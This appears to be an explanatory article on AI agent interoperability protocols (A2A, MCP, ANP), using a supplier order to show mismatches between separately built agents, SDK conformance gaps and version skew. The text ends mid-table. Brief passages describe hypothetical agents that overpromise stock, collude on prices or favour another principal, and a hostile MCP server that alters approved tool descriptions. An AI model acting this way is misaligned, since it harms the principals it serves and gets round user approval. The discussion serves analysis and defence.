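# Interoperability standards for AI agents and the risk of mismatch between separately built systems

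## What separately built agents must agree on

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most agents today combine a large language model with written instructions, a memory, and tools such as a web browser or access to a company's stock records. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents now send requests to other agents as well as to people, and the two agents may have been built by companies that have never worked together. Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange messages and use them for a joint task.

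Agent interoperability is now a matter of official policy in the United States. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that agents already manage emails, write code and shop for goods. It warned of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if people could not count on agents to be reliable and to work with one another.

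An interoperability standard usually takes the form of a protocol, a set of rules for which messages the parties may send, in what form and in what order. The specification is the document that states these rules. An implementation is software written to follow the specification, and one specification can have many implementations. Two well-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which an agent uses tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which one agent hands work to another. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant to let agents from different vendors work together without access to each other's internal state. Whatever one agent's builders assumed therefore stays hidden from the other side unless a message reveals it.

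### One order, five levels

Suppose a manufacturer is running out of a part. Its purchasing agent, built by one software company, sends an order for 500 parts by Friday to a supplier's sales agent, built by another. The manufacturer is the first agent's principal, and the supplier is the second's. The order can fail on five levels: delivery, format, meaning, habit and goal.

Separately built agents must first agree on how to ensure that each order arrives and is counted only once. If an order arrives but the supplier's reply is lost, the buyer's agent can't tell which of the two messages went missing. After a minute it sends the order again, and the supplier's agent books 1,000 parts instead of 500. The usual fix is to give the order an identifier that stays the same on every retry, so that the receiver can recognise duplicates. This works only if the sender reuses the identifier and the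 receiver checks it.

Next, the message needs a format that both programs can process. The supplier's software reads the number of parts from a field named "quantity", but the buyer's agent sends it in a field named "qty". Strict software rejects the message, which makes the error visible. Lenient software ignores the unrecognised field, defaults to a quantity of one, and ships a single part.

Two agents can exchange correctly delivered and formatted messages and still interpret "by Friday" differently. If the buyer's agent means the day the parts reach the factory, but the supplier's agent means the day they leave the warehouse, the parts could go out on Friday afternoon and arrive on Tuesday. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, illustrates the problem with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield." A human travel agent would ask which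 Springfield the customer means. Current protocols carry and parse the instruction correctly, but they have no built-in step for asking that question.

Separately built agents must agree on what to do when a message leaves the next step open. Suppose a supplier's agent replies that the parts are available and holds them for an hour, pending confirmation. The buyer's agent sends no confirmation, because an acceptance was final in every exchange its builders tested. The hold expires, and the parts go back into general stock. Either practice would have worked if both agents had followed it. A convention is one of several equally good practices, and it works only if all parties follow the same one. An agent may get its conventions from a programmer, its instructions or its training.

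The fifth level is the goal. There is nothing wrong with any message, and the supplier's agent accepts the order and reads it correctly. It then sells the 500 parts to another customer who offers more, because the supplier instructed it to maximise revenue.

In the last three cases, both agents' message logs show no sign of a problem. The manufacturer finds out on Friday, when the loading bay is empty, and can't tell from that whether the cause was a misread deadline or a broken promise, which need quite different remedies.

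Similar divisions existed before language-model agents. ISO/IEC (2019), an international standard for the Internet of Things (networked devices such as sensors), splits interoperability into five facets, and its drafters expected the other facets to be much more challenging than transport and format. Yuan and colleagues use three layers. The five levels here correspond roughly to both schemes as follows.

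| Level | What the two agents must agree on | Layer in Yuan and colleagues | Facet in ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Whether a message arrived, and how often it counts | Communication | Transport |
| Format | Field names, data types, structure | Syntactic | Syntactic |
| Meaning | What the words and values refer to | Semantic | Semantic |
| Habit | What each side does where the message leaves it open | None | Behavioural |
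| Goal | What outcome each side is working for | None | None (policy comes nearest) |

The levels match only loosely towards the bottom. Behavioural interoperability in the ISO/IEC standard means that the actual result achieves the expected outcome, which covers more than habit. Policy interoperability means that the exchange complies with the laws and organisational rules that apply to both systems, but two agents can comply with all of those while working for opposite outcomes. A standard for sensors could omit a goal level because sensors, unlike sales agents, do not bargain.

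### Two senses of misalignment

Writers on AI use the word "misalignment" for two different things, and both can spoil the order.

In research on teams of language models, "misalignment" often means that the agents fail to work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a much-used catalogue of such failures, organises 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes, and "inter-agent misalignment" is one of its three main groups. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark that builds on MAST, defines the term as failure to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. That definition does not include bad goals, whereas in AI safety "misalignment" usually refers to goals. Here, "mismatched assumptions" means that two agents take different things for granted about a message, a task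 or each other, though neither intends harm. "Goal misalignment" means that an agent pursues something other than what its principal, or the people affected, want.

Mismatched assumptions can do serious damage on their own. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to one in September 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigated it. The craft regularly fired its thrusters to take momentum out of its flywheels, and ground software recorded the size of each push in a file that the navigators' trajectory models used. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface documents required metric units (newton-seconds), but the software delivered pound-seconds, and the navigators assumed that the file met the requirement. The models therefore underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45,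 and the errors added up over nine months. After the last planned course correction, the craft was supposed to pass Mars at a height of 226 kilometres. The board later estimated that the actual height was 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 kilometres that the craft could have survived.

Both teams wanted a working orbiter, and the data arrived. The fault lay at the level of meaning, because a number in pound-seconds looks just like a number in newton-seconds. A correct specification existed, but one implementation departed from it, and the people on the receiving side trusted the document instead of checking the data. One of their methods for calculating the orbit kept placing the craft closer to the planet than the others did, which was some warning, but nobody resolved the discrepancy.

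In that case, at least one program violated its own specification. A 2011 case shows that separately built programs can fail together even when each works as specified. The biologist Michael Eisen found an out-of-print book on fly genetics listed on Amazon for more than a million dollars. Two sellers offered copies, and each used a program to set its price. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the first program set its price at 99.83% of the second seller's, while the second set its price at 127% of the first's. Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, or roughly tenfold over ten rounds. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before one of the sellers noticed.

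Each seller's pricing rule was sensible by itself. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives Eisen's explanation that the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, while the second presumably owned no copy and had to charge enough extra to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. Either rule works against a seller who prices in some other way, but when the two rules respond to each other, nothing stops the price from rising. The stakes were low in this case, but the mechanism is general. *The Ineliminable Anchor* concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, since accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed.

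Both of these cases involve simple programs, but there is also some statistical evidence for language models. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of models debate questions over several rounds, then compared 500 debates that ended in a right answer with debates that ended in a wrong one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but coordination failures appeared in 14% of the successful debates and 53% of the failed ones. One research team set up all the agents and gave them a common task, so rival principals cannot explain the difference. The correlation may not be causal, since a hard question might produce both a disorderly debate and a wrong answer. The labels for these failures also came largely from other language models, though they agreed well with human judgements on a sample.

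Goal misalignment can occur even when agents understand each other, so a shared dictionary would not prevent it. The sales agent that diverts the 500 parts is serving its own principal at the manufacturer's expense. It could also fail its own principal. If its builders trained it to accept as many orders as possible, it may promise parts that the supplier does not have, and then both companies lose.

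### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into three categories, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. The order for parts can illustrate all three.

- **Miscoordination** is failure to cooperate despite a common goal. Both companies want the sale, and it lapses because one agent waits for a confirmation that the other never sends.
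- **Conflict** is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. The two agents hold out over the price until Friday has passed, and both companies lose a deal that would have suited them.
- **Collusion** is cooperation where there should be none. The sales agents of two rival suppliers fall into matching each other's price increases, and the manufacturer pays.

Mismatched assumptions lead most directly to miscoordination, but they can also contribute to conflict. Hammond and colleagues list private information, which one agent has and the other lacks, among the causes of both. Collusion, by contrast, requires agents to coordinate well, so better agreement on delivery, format, meaning and habit would, if anything, make it easier.

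A manufacturer and its supplier share an interest in a sale but disagree about the terms, so a single late delivery may involve both miscoordination and conflict. Making each agent perfectly loyal to its own principal would solve only part of the problem. As Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. For example, if the supplier prefers a higher bidder, its loyal sales agent will favor that bidder over the manufacturer.

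The taxonomy covers what can happen but gives no frequencies. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the work, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

### Which levels a standard can fix

The central question is which of the five levels a common standard can fix. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 existing protocols and found increasingly mature support for delivery and format, but little for clarifying a request, aligning context or verifying that an action matches what the sender meant. Developers fill the gap with their own prompts and connecting code, which differ from one company to the next. *Agent-OSI* (2026) proposes an architecture for agents on a decentralised internet, with a top layer called "Semantic Interoperability and Orchestration". That layer standardises machine-checkable descriptions of tools and capabilities,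 but the proposal leaves deeper agreement on meaning to future research.

Part of the obstacle is money. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (2026), a study of the construction sector, describes how IFC, the industry's shared format for building data, fell short of its promise of common meaning for decades. The study attributes this more to economics than to technology, because everyone benefits from shared definitions but the individual firm bears the cost of adopting them. It also raises the problem of whether firms will open their data to one another's agents at all, which comes before all five levels.

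Standardising meaning may not be necessary. The same study describes a serious alternative, which is to leave the data untidy and make the agents tolerant of it. Older software did not have this option, but a language model can send a message to check whether the parts should leave or arrive by Friday. However, an agent has to detect the ambiguity before it can check. The supplier's agent in the example treated "by Friday" as having only one meaning and shipped the parts accordingly.

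A standard sets rules before an exchange begins, so that each side can check the other's messages against them. This works well for delivery and format. For meaning and habit, someone has to foresee each particular ambiguity and write a rule that removes it. It is hard to see what rule could cover goals, since a supplier that prefers to sell elsewhere can send valid messages throughout the exchange.

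## How the current agent protocols carry a request

The order for 500 parts can pass through both of the best-known agent protocols. The manufacturer's purchasing agent sends it to the supplier's sales agent through A2A, and the sales agent then checks the supplier's stock through MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer and A2A, which links agents as peers, the horizontal layer.

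### How both protocols came under one foundation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM merged its competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol, into A2A that August. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP among its first projects. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), A2A version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and A2A moved to the new foundation on 17 August.

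The two protocols still have separate specifications, and a program written for one needs extra code to use the other. MCP versions take their names from their release dates, and the current one is 2026-07-28. In November 2026, MCP's maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that they would publish a new version every six months, with the next planned for 30 March 2027.

The available adoption figures come from the projects themselves. In the release post for the July version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across their four main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code through which most developers use a protocol. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems often download the same code again each time they rebuild a program. The A2A project claims the backing of more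 than 150 organisations and use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. However, an organisation can back a protocol without sending much through it, and the project's statement gives no count of agents or tasks.

Large software companies have built A2A into their products. Microsoft (2026) says its Agent Framework lets developers replace a local agent with a remote A2A agent without changing the calling code. A common protocol should make such replacements easy, but if the remote agent interprets "by Friday" differently from the local one, developers won't be able to tell from the calling code.

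### Finding the supplier's agent

Before the purchasing agent can order anything, it needs to know that the sales agent exists and how to reach it. Under Google's A2A specification, the supplier must publish an agent card, which describes its agent in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values. The purchasing agent can fetch the card from a fixed place on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It can also find the card through a registry, or its builders can enter the address by hand.

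Every card must contain the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts requests, the optional features it supports, the content types it can receive and return, and a list of skills. Each skill, such as "Take orders for machine parts", has an identifier, a description and search tags, and the supplier can add sample requests. Ghumare regards these samples as more like product copy than documentation, because other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work.

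The specification calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" and has no field for listing the details an order must contain. If the supplier needs a part number and a delivery address, it can say so in the description, but the purchasing agent's model may not act on it. The supplier can also define an extension, a documented addition to the protocol identified by its own web address, and mark it as required on the card. This gives the two companies a stricter agreement, but someone has to write the extension and both companies have to implement it.

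The supplier may also sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't verify the card's claims, so a supplier that usually delivers late can still sign a card that promises next-day delivery.

The card also lists the ways a caller can prove its identity. The sales agent must authenticate every request, but the companies arrange the credentials outside the protocol. The supplier's own policy determines what an authenticated customer may do, such as whether this purchasing agent may order 500 parts on credit.

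### Sending the order

A2A offers three standard encodings, called bindings, for its operations. Two of them use JSON-RPC and gRPC, which are established methods for one program to call a function in another. JSON-RPC uses JSON text, and gRPC uses a compact binary format. The third binding uses ordinary web requests. The card lists the supplier's interfaces in order of preference, and the purchasing agent must use the first one it supports. If the supplier lists JSON-RPC, gRPC and web requests in that order, and the purchasing agent supports only the last two, it must use gRPC.

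The A2A specification requires every agent that offers several bindings to provide the same functions through each. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, lists the equivalent operations. For example, a client sends a message with `SendMessage` in JSON-RPC and gRPC, and with `POST /message:send` as a web request.

As a web request, the order could look like this:

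```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "order-7041",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please supply these parts by Friday." },
      { "data": { "partNumber": "B-12", "quantity": 500 },
        "mediaType": "application/json" }
    ]
  }
}
```

- `message` contains everything that the purchasing agent wants to communicate. Optional settings, such as how to receive updates, would go beside it.
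- `messageId` is an identifier that the sender makes up.
- `role` gives the direction of the message. `ROLE_USER` marks a message from the client, the side that makes the request, even when the client is a program and no human is involved.
- `parts` is the content, and it needs at least one entry. Each part must hold exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data.
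- `text` is free text, here in English.
- `data` can be any JSON value. The names `partNumber` and `quantity` are the manufacturer's own choice.
- `mediaType` is an optional label for the kind of content in a part.

A header outside the message states the protocol version, and the sales agent must return an error if it does not support that version.

The A2A specification sets strict rules for the format of a message but few for the order it carries. If the purchasing agent writes "qty" instead of "quantity", the message is still valid A2A, because `data` accepts anything. The specification also has no rule for which part prevails if the quantity is 500 in the text part and 50 in the data part. The protocol's own timestamps must use one international format and one time zone, but the two agents can interpret "Friday" in a text part differently.

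A2A requires every message to have an identifier, but the supplier's agent "may" use it to detect duplicates and does not have to. A purchasing agent that resends an order therefore can't rely on the supplier's agent to book it only once. It would be safer for the purchasing agent to list its existing tasks first, which version 1.0 allows, and resend the order only if it is missing, but the specification does not require this check.

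### The order as a task

The sales agent chooses whether to answer with a message or a task. A message suits a simple question, such as one about opening hours. A task is a record of the work with its own identifier and current state. If the sales agent replies to the order with a plain message such as "Thank you, we'll see to it", the purchasing agent has no task to follow or cancel.

A task has one of nine states. "Submitted" and "working" cover work in progress. "Input required" and "authorisation required" mean that the sales agent has paused until it gets something it needs. "Completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" are final, and a task in any of them accepts no further messages. The ninth, "unspecified", stands for an unknown state.

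The "input required" state gives the sales agent a standard way to ask what the manufacturer meant by "Friday". The sales agent attaches its question to the task, and the purchasing agent replies with a message that carries the task's identifier. In the specification's example, an agent asked to book a flight responds by asking for the departure and destination cities. Yuan and colleagues are therefore a little too harsh on A2A when they conclude that current protocols have no built-in step for clarification. But the sales agent may not realize it needs to ask, because "by Friday" looks complete, while the flight request is obviously missing information.

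The same "input required" state could have kept the order from lapsing when the buyer's agent sent no confirmation. A sales agent that holds the parts for an hour can set the task to this state to show that the buyer must respond next. However, the status has no field for a deadline, so the sales agent would have to put the one-hour limit in free text or in a custom field that the buyer's agent may not understand.

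The specification also leaves open what "completed" means for an order. It defines a completed task as one that has finished successfully, but the task could be to book the order, to ship the parts or to deliver them. Suppose the sales agent books the order and marks the task as completed, while the purchasing agent takes "completed" to mean delivered. Both agents have followed the protocol, but the manufacturer may stop looking for another source days before the parts leave the warehouse.

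### Progress, result and cancellation

An order can stay open for days, so the purchasing agent needs some way to learn of changes. By default, its request to send the message does not return until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer and a bad choice for a twenty-minute job. The purchasing agent can set `returnImmediately` to get the task back at once. (Elsewhere, the specification requires the same operation to return immediately in every case, which contradicts its own default.)

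The purchasing agent can then follow the task in three ways. It can poll, requesting the current state from time to time. It can keep a connection open and receive a stream of updates, which must arrive in the order the sales agent generated them. Or it can register a web address to which the sales agent sends notifications. Streaming and notifications are optional, and the card shows whether the supplier offers them.

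None of these guarantees that every message arrives. The sales agent must try at least once to deliver each notification, but it may give up after repeated failures. It also does not have to keep every status message in the task's history, and Google's specification warns developers not to rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the sales agent mentions only in a status message that it can supply just 400 parts, and the connection drops, the purchasing agent could miss this limit.

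Results should therefore go into an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. An artifact has an identifier and one or more parts, in the same form as the parts of a message. For the order of 500 parts, the artifact might be an order confirmation, as a PDF file or as structured data. The purchasing agent can state which content types it accepts, and the sales agent should take account of them. The protocol does not specify what an order confirmation must include, so one supplier may give a delivery date and another only an order number.

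If the manufacturer decides to cancel the order, its purchasing agent sends a cancellation request with the task's identifier. The sales agent tries to cancel the task, though it may not succeed, and returns the task in its updated state. Repeating the request has no further effect, so the purchasing agent can safely retry it. The specification does not cover whether the parts go back on the shelf or who pays for the packing. Those depend on the contract between the two companies.

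Cancellation also depends on when the supplier marks a task "completed". If the sales agent closed the task on Monday after booking the order, a cancellation request on Wednesday produces an error, even if the parts are still on the shelf. The purchasing agent would have to open a new task and ask in words to cancel the earlier order. If the supplier instead keeps tasks open until delivery, the standard cancellation request remains available all week.

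### Looking up the stock through MCP

While the task is in the "working" state, the sales agent has to find out whether the supplier has 500 parts. The purchasing agent can't observe this step, because A2A covers only the exchange between the two agents.

In MCP, the client is the part of the sales agent that makes requests. The server is a program in front of the stock database that offers tools, which are functions the model can call. The client and server first have to establish what they both support. In the previous version, they did this in an opening exchange that started a session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both the exchange and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the client can send a `server/discover` request to get the server's capabilities in advance.

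The client then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a description of each tool. In the format that the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification uses, the supplier's tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_stock",
  "description": "Get the number of units in stock for a part",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "partNumber": { "type": "string" } },
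    "required": ["partNumber"]
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool, and the model reads the `description` to learn what the tool is for. The `inputSchema` defines the arguments in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the structure of JSON data. Here it requires one argument, `partNumber`, which must be a string of characters. An A2A skill has no equivalent field. A program can therefore check a call to the stock database against a published list of arguments, but it can't check the order for 500 parts that way unless the two companies have agreed on a format of their own.

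The lookup itself takes four steps, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification sets out in a diagram:

1. The model selects `get_stock` and supplies "B-12" as the part number.
2. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument.
3. The server queries the database and returns the result.
4. The client passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

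Suppose the server returns 620. The schema has ensured that the part number arrived under the right name and as the right type of value, but it can't ensure that the model uses "in stock" in the same sense as the database team. If the figure includes 300 units that the supplier has already promised to other customers, only 320 are free. In that case, the sales agent accepts an order that the supplier can't fill, and the manufacturer sees only an ordinary confirmation.

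If the sales agent reserves the parts, the server has to link the reservation to a later confirmation. Without sessions, the server does this by returning a handle, such as "hold-88", which the model includes in its next call. The maintainers found that explicit handles work better than session data hidden in the connection, because the model can see them and carry them from one tool to another. But a model that drops or confuses the handle will lose track of the reservation.

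MCP also has a way to pause for more information. If the supplier wants a manager to approve any reservation above 400 units, the server answers a call for a larger one with a result marked `input_required` and a question. The client then repeats the call with the manager's answer attached. As in A2A, the specification defines how to pass on the question, and the server's developers decide when to ask one.

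The sales agent's model translates between the two protocols, turning an A2A message into an MCP call and the MCP result into an A2A reply. Neither specification governs these translations. In an older ordering system, a programmer would have written and tested a fixed rule for copying the quantity from one form to the other. Here, the model may work out how to transfer the quantity anew for each order.

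### Other designs

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, is designed for agents whose owners have had no previous contact. While A2A relies on the login systems that companies already use, ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a digital identity that its owner controls with a cryptographic key. Two agents can then authenticate each other without setting up an account. Skipping that step would matter little to a manufacturer that has bought from the same supplier for years, but it could save a lot of work for one that contacts a hundred unfamiliar suppliers. The identifier proves only who holds the key, so an unfamiliar supplier with a valid one may still fail to deliver.

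ANP's agent descriptions use JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which a field such as "price" can link to a published definition. A "meta-protocol" layer also lets two agents negotiate, in natural language if necessary, which message format to use for the rest of their exchange. This gives them more freedom than A2A, which sets the format in its specification, but they have to understand each other well enough to negotiate before they have a common format.

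A protocol with a narrow scope can specify more. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, covers only purchases and can work as an extension of A2A. In plain A2A, a supplier can check which customer an agent belongs to but has no standard proof that the customer wanted a particular order. The payments protocol adds signed "mandates", which record what a buyer has authorised an agent to buy.

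For the order of 500 parts, A2A and MCP divide the work between specification and builders as follows.

| Step | What the specification fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: finding the agent | Where the card is and which fields it must have | Whether the description is accurate, and which details an order needs |
| A2A: identifying the caller | Authentication of every request | How to obtain credentials, and what a customer may order |
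| A2A: choosing an interface | The first listed interface that the buyer's agent supports | Which interfaces the supplier offers |
| A2A: sending the message | Message identifier, direction, and the four kinds of part | Field names inside the order, the meaning of "by Friday", and whether to detect duplicates |
| A2A: tracking the task | Nine states, four of them final | What counts as "completed", and when to ask a question |
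| A2A: following progress | Three methods, and the order of updates in a stream | Which optional methods to offer, and which messages to keep |
| A2A: returning the result | The structure of an artifact | What an order confirmation includes |
| A2A: cancelling | The form of the request, and an error if the task is already final | Whether cancellation succeeds, and what happens to the goods and the costs |
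| MCP: declaring capabilities | Protocol version and client capabilities in every request | Which optional features each side supports |
| MCP: describing the tool | Name, description, and a schema for the arguments | What "in stock" includes |
| MCP: calling the tool | The form of the call and of a request for more input | Whether the model makes the call, and how it uses the answer |

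## How implementations of one specification come to differ

Much of the variation that A2A and MCP allow is deliberate. Both specifications use capitalized keywords to show how strict each rule is, following RFC 2119, a convention that internet engineers published in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. Two programs can therefore conform to the same specification and still behave differently.

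Designers leave some rules optional because the users of a protocol have different needs. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) compares an agent whose tools change while it works with one whose tools stay the same. The first needs a notice whenever its tools change. If the notice were a MUST for everyone, the builders of the second would have to write code that never runs. Other rules are absolute only under a condition, such as a login rule that binds servers on the web but not programs on the user's own computer.

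Each optional feature in a protocol makes it less likely that two programs will both support all of them. Suppose a protocol has ten optional features, and each program has an independent 90% chance of supporting each one. The chance that one program supports all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that both programs in a pair do is 0.9^20, or about 12%. For that chance to reach 90%, each program would need about a 99.5% chance of supporting each feature.

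Real pairings usually do better than this. An exchange that needs only two of the ten features works in 66% of pairings (0.9^4), and two programs built on the same SDK tend to lack the same features. A gap also does less harm if one side declares it to the other. For example, A2A's agent card shows whether the supplier's agent can stream updates, so a buyer's agent can poll instead if it can't. Problems arise when one side relies on a behaviour that the other lacks but hasn't declared missing.

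### What ten SDKs left out

Yang and colleagues measured how many of MCP's rules are implemented in working code. They counted 275 rules in the specification, of which only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are conditional requirements, and the remaining 138 are recommended or optional.

They then checked all 275 rules against MCP's ten official SDKs, each written for a different programming language. Their tool first listed each SDK's functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. For each rule, a language model searched this list, read the matching code and judged whether the SDK implemented the rule. If the model's confidence was too low, it searched again with new keywords, and as a last resort searched the whole codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87.

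The tool flagged 1,270 missing implementations, or 46% of all the checks. Human experts reviewed a sample of 20 flagged and 20 unflagged rules for each SDK. They confirmed 172 of the 200 flags (86% precision), but only 13 of the 20 for Python. Among the 200 unflagged rules, they found 27 gaps the tool had missed. At these rates, about 1,100 of the flags are real and the tool missed nearly 200 other gaps, so its total is more reliable than any single flag.

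| SDK | Flagged as missing (of 275 rules) | Unconditional requirements missing (of 59) | Other rules missing (of 216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 | 62 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 | 62 |
| Python | 93 | 17 | 76 |
| C# | 98 | 22 | 76 |
| Java | 106 | 24 | 82 |
| Rust | 116 | 26 | 90 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 | 111 |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 | 132 |
| Swift | 170 | 35 | 135 |
| PHP | 211 | 42 | 169 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that SDK developers tend to carry out the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. Their own counts do not bear this out. Across the ten SDKs, the tool flagged 275 of 590 unconditional requirements (47%) and 995 of 2,160 other rules (46%). Most of the gaps concern optional rules simply because most of the rules are optional. (The paper's figures contain small errors. The text gives 202 gaps for PHP, which fits the total of 275 rules better than the 211 in the table, but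 the correction would move either percentage by less than two points.)

Gaps vary far more between SDKs than between the two kinds of rule. The Go, TypeScript, Python and C# SDKs have the fewest. According to the Model Context Protocol release post of July 2026, the same four now make up Tier 1, the group that the maintainers expect to support each new version promptly. This match is not very surprising, because the maintainers award tiers partly on test results, but it suggests that the work put into an SDK matters more than the keyword in a rule. Yang and colleagues recommend turning a small set of security recommendations into MUSTs, but these results suggest that the change would help only if developers also implemented the rules.

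One of the gaps that maintainers acknowledged concerns a mandatory requirement, marked MUST in the specification. An MCP client must not send a server any login token except one issued by that server's authorisation service. The Python SDK checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not where it came from, so a client could send one server's token to another. The Python maintainers gave the bug report their highest priority.

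### A notice that one SDK sends and another omits

Two SDKs can also differ without either breaking a mandatory rule. MCP recommends that a server that has declared support for tool-change notices send one whenever its list of tools changes. In the TypeScript SDK, the code that updates a tool also sends the notice. The Python SDK that Yang and colleagues examined had a function for sending the notice but did not call it when a developer added a tool, so developers who wanted clients to receive the notice had to know about the function and call it themselves.

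Suppose the supplier corrects its misleading stock figure with a new tool, `get_free_stock`, that subtracts the parts already promised to other customers. If the server uses the TypeScript SDK, the sales agent receives a notice and can fetch the new list of tools. If the server uses the Python SDK, a sales agent that waits for a notice will keep calling `get_stock` and accepting orders that the supplier can't fill. The sales agent's builders may have tested it only against TypeScript servers, where waiting for the notice worked every time.

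Yang and colleagues are more concerned about security. A hostile server could change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Without a notice, the altered text may reach the model without the user knowing. MCP's security team acknowledged the problem and agreed that servers should declare such changes as a best practice. But the notice is weak protection against a hostile server, because the server itself is supposed to send it, and its operator can leave it out with any SDK. A missing notice most reliably hurts the customers of honest servers, whose agents work from an outdated tool list.

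The study's security claims also warrant some skepticism. A language model then judged whether each gap would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message, and it labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 gaps exploitable. Because the label covers 99.6% of the gaps, it does little to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. If 14% of the flags are mistaken, more than 170 of the gaps labelled exploitable do not exist.

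Yang and colleagues submitted only 26 reports to maintainers, who acknowledged 20 of them. Maintainers confirmed all three reports sent through MCP's private security channel. The other 23 were public, so the researchers described the missing behaviour but no method of attack. Acknowledging one of these public reports confirms that the SDK lacks the behaviour, but not that an attack would work. Maintainers marked five of the Python reports as duplicates of a plan for conformance tests, which would check each SDK against the specification.

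The study's counts are based on the MCP version of 18 June 2025, and two more versions have come out since. The November version added icons for tools, advice on naming them and a new way to request information from users, among other changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July version has a much longer change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It removes the "ping" message, which one side sends to check that the other is still there. Another gap the study found was that the Python SDK had no setting for how often to send pings. Under the July version, clients also get tool-change notices only if they subscribe to them.

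The July version also requires every tool list to carry a freshness time, which is how long the client can reuse the list. A sales agent that fetches the list again when this time runs out will find `get_free_stock` even if no notice arrives. This makes the old gap less harmful without requiring any SDK to close it. The 1,270 flags concern SDKs written for a protocol that has since changed a good deal, so a count against the current version could be higher or lower.

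### When one side has upgraded

Even a complete implementation falls out of step when the specification changes. Engineers call this version skew. A2A went through a severe case in 2026, when version 1.0 replaced version 0.3. Part of the order for 500 parts would have looked like this under version 0.3:

```json
{
  "role": "user",
  "parts": [
    { "kind": "text", "text": "Please supply these parts by Friday." }
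  ]
}
```

Under version 1.0, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please supply these parts by Friday." }
  ]
}
```

The request is the same in both forms, but a program written for one may not be able to read the other. Older programs used `kind` to tell whether a part held text, a file or data. Programs written for version 1.0 use the name of the field that is present (`text` in this case). Version 1.0 also renamed the task states, so a client that waits for "completed" will not recognise `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. Ghumare lists further changes to the names of operations and to the agent card, where an ordered list of interfaces replaced the single web address.

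A2A's designers made these changes to put the definitions of all messages in one machine-readable file, from which the three encodings follow. According to the Google specification, a single source reduces "specification drift", the slow separation of documents that are supposed to agree. The move should therefore reduce differences in the long run, although it created a large one in the short run. In the programme of AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe, a developer conference held in September 2026, two A2A maintainers call the breaking changes "unavoidable" on the way to a durable standard.

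The SDKs adopted the specification at different times. The JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 on 22 July, more than four months after the specification became final. A2A now has SDKs in six languages, and Ghumare warns developers to plan for the delays between them. Products built on the SDKs then have to adopt the change too. Microsoft describes its move to the new A2A SDK as a breaking change for both the calling and receiving sides of its Agent Framework.

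In *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, Olejniczak, a customer engineer at Google Cloud, tested how the two versions interact. He built clients and servers with versions 0.3.25 and 1.0.0 of the Python SDK and tried every pairing, with the new server in two configurations. In the table, the buyer's agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the server.

| | Supplier's agent reads with 0.3 | Supplier's agent reads with 1.0 |
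|---|---|---|
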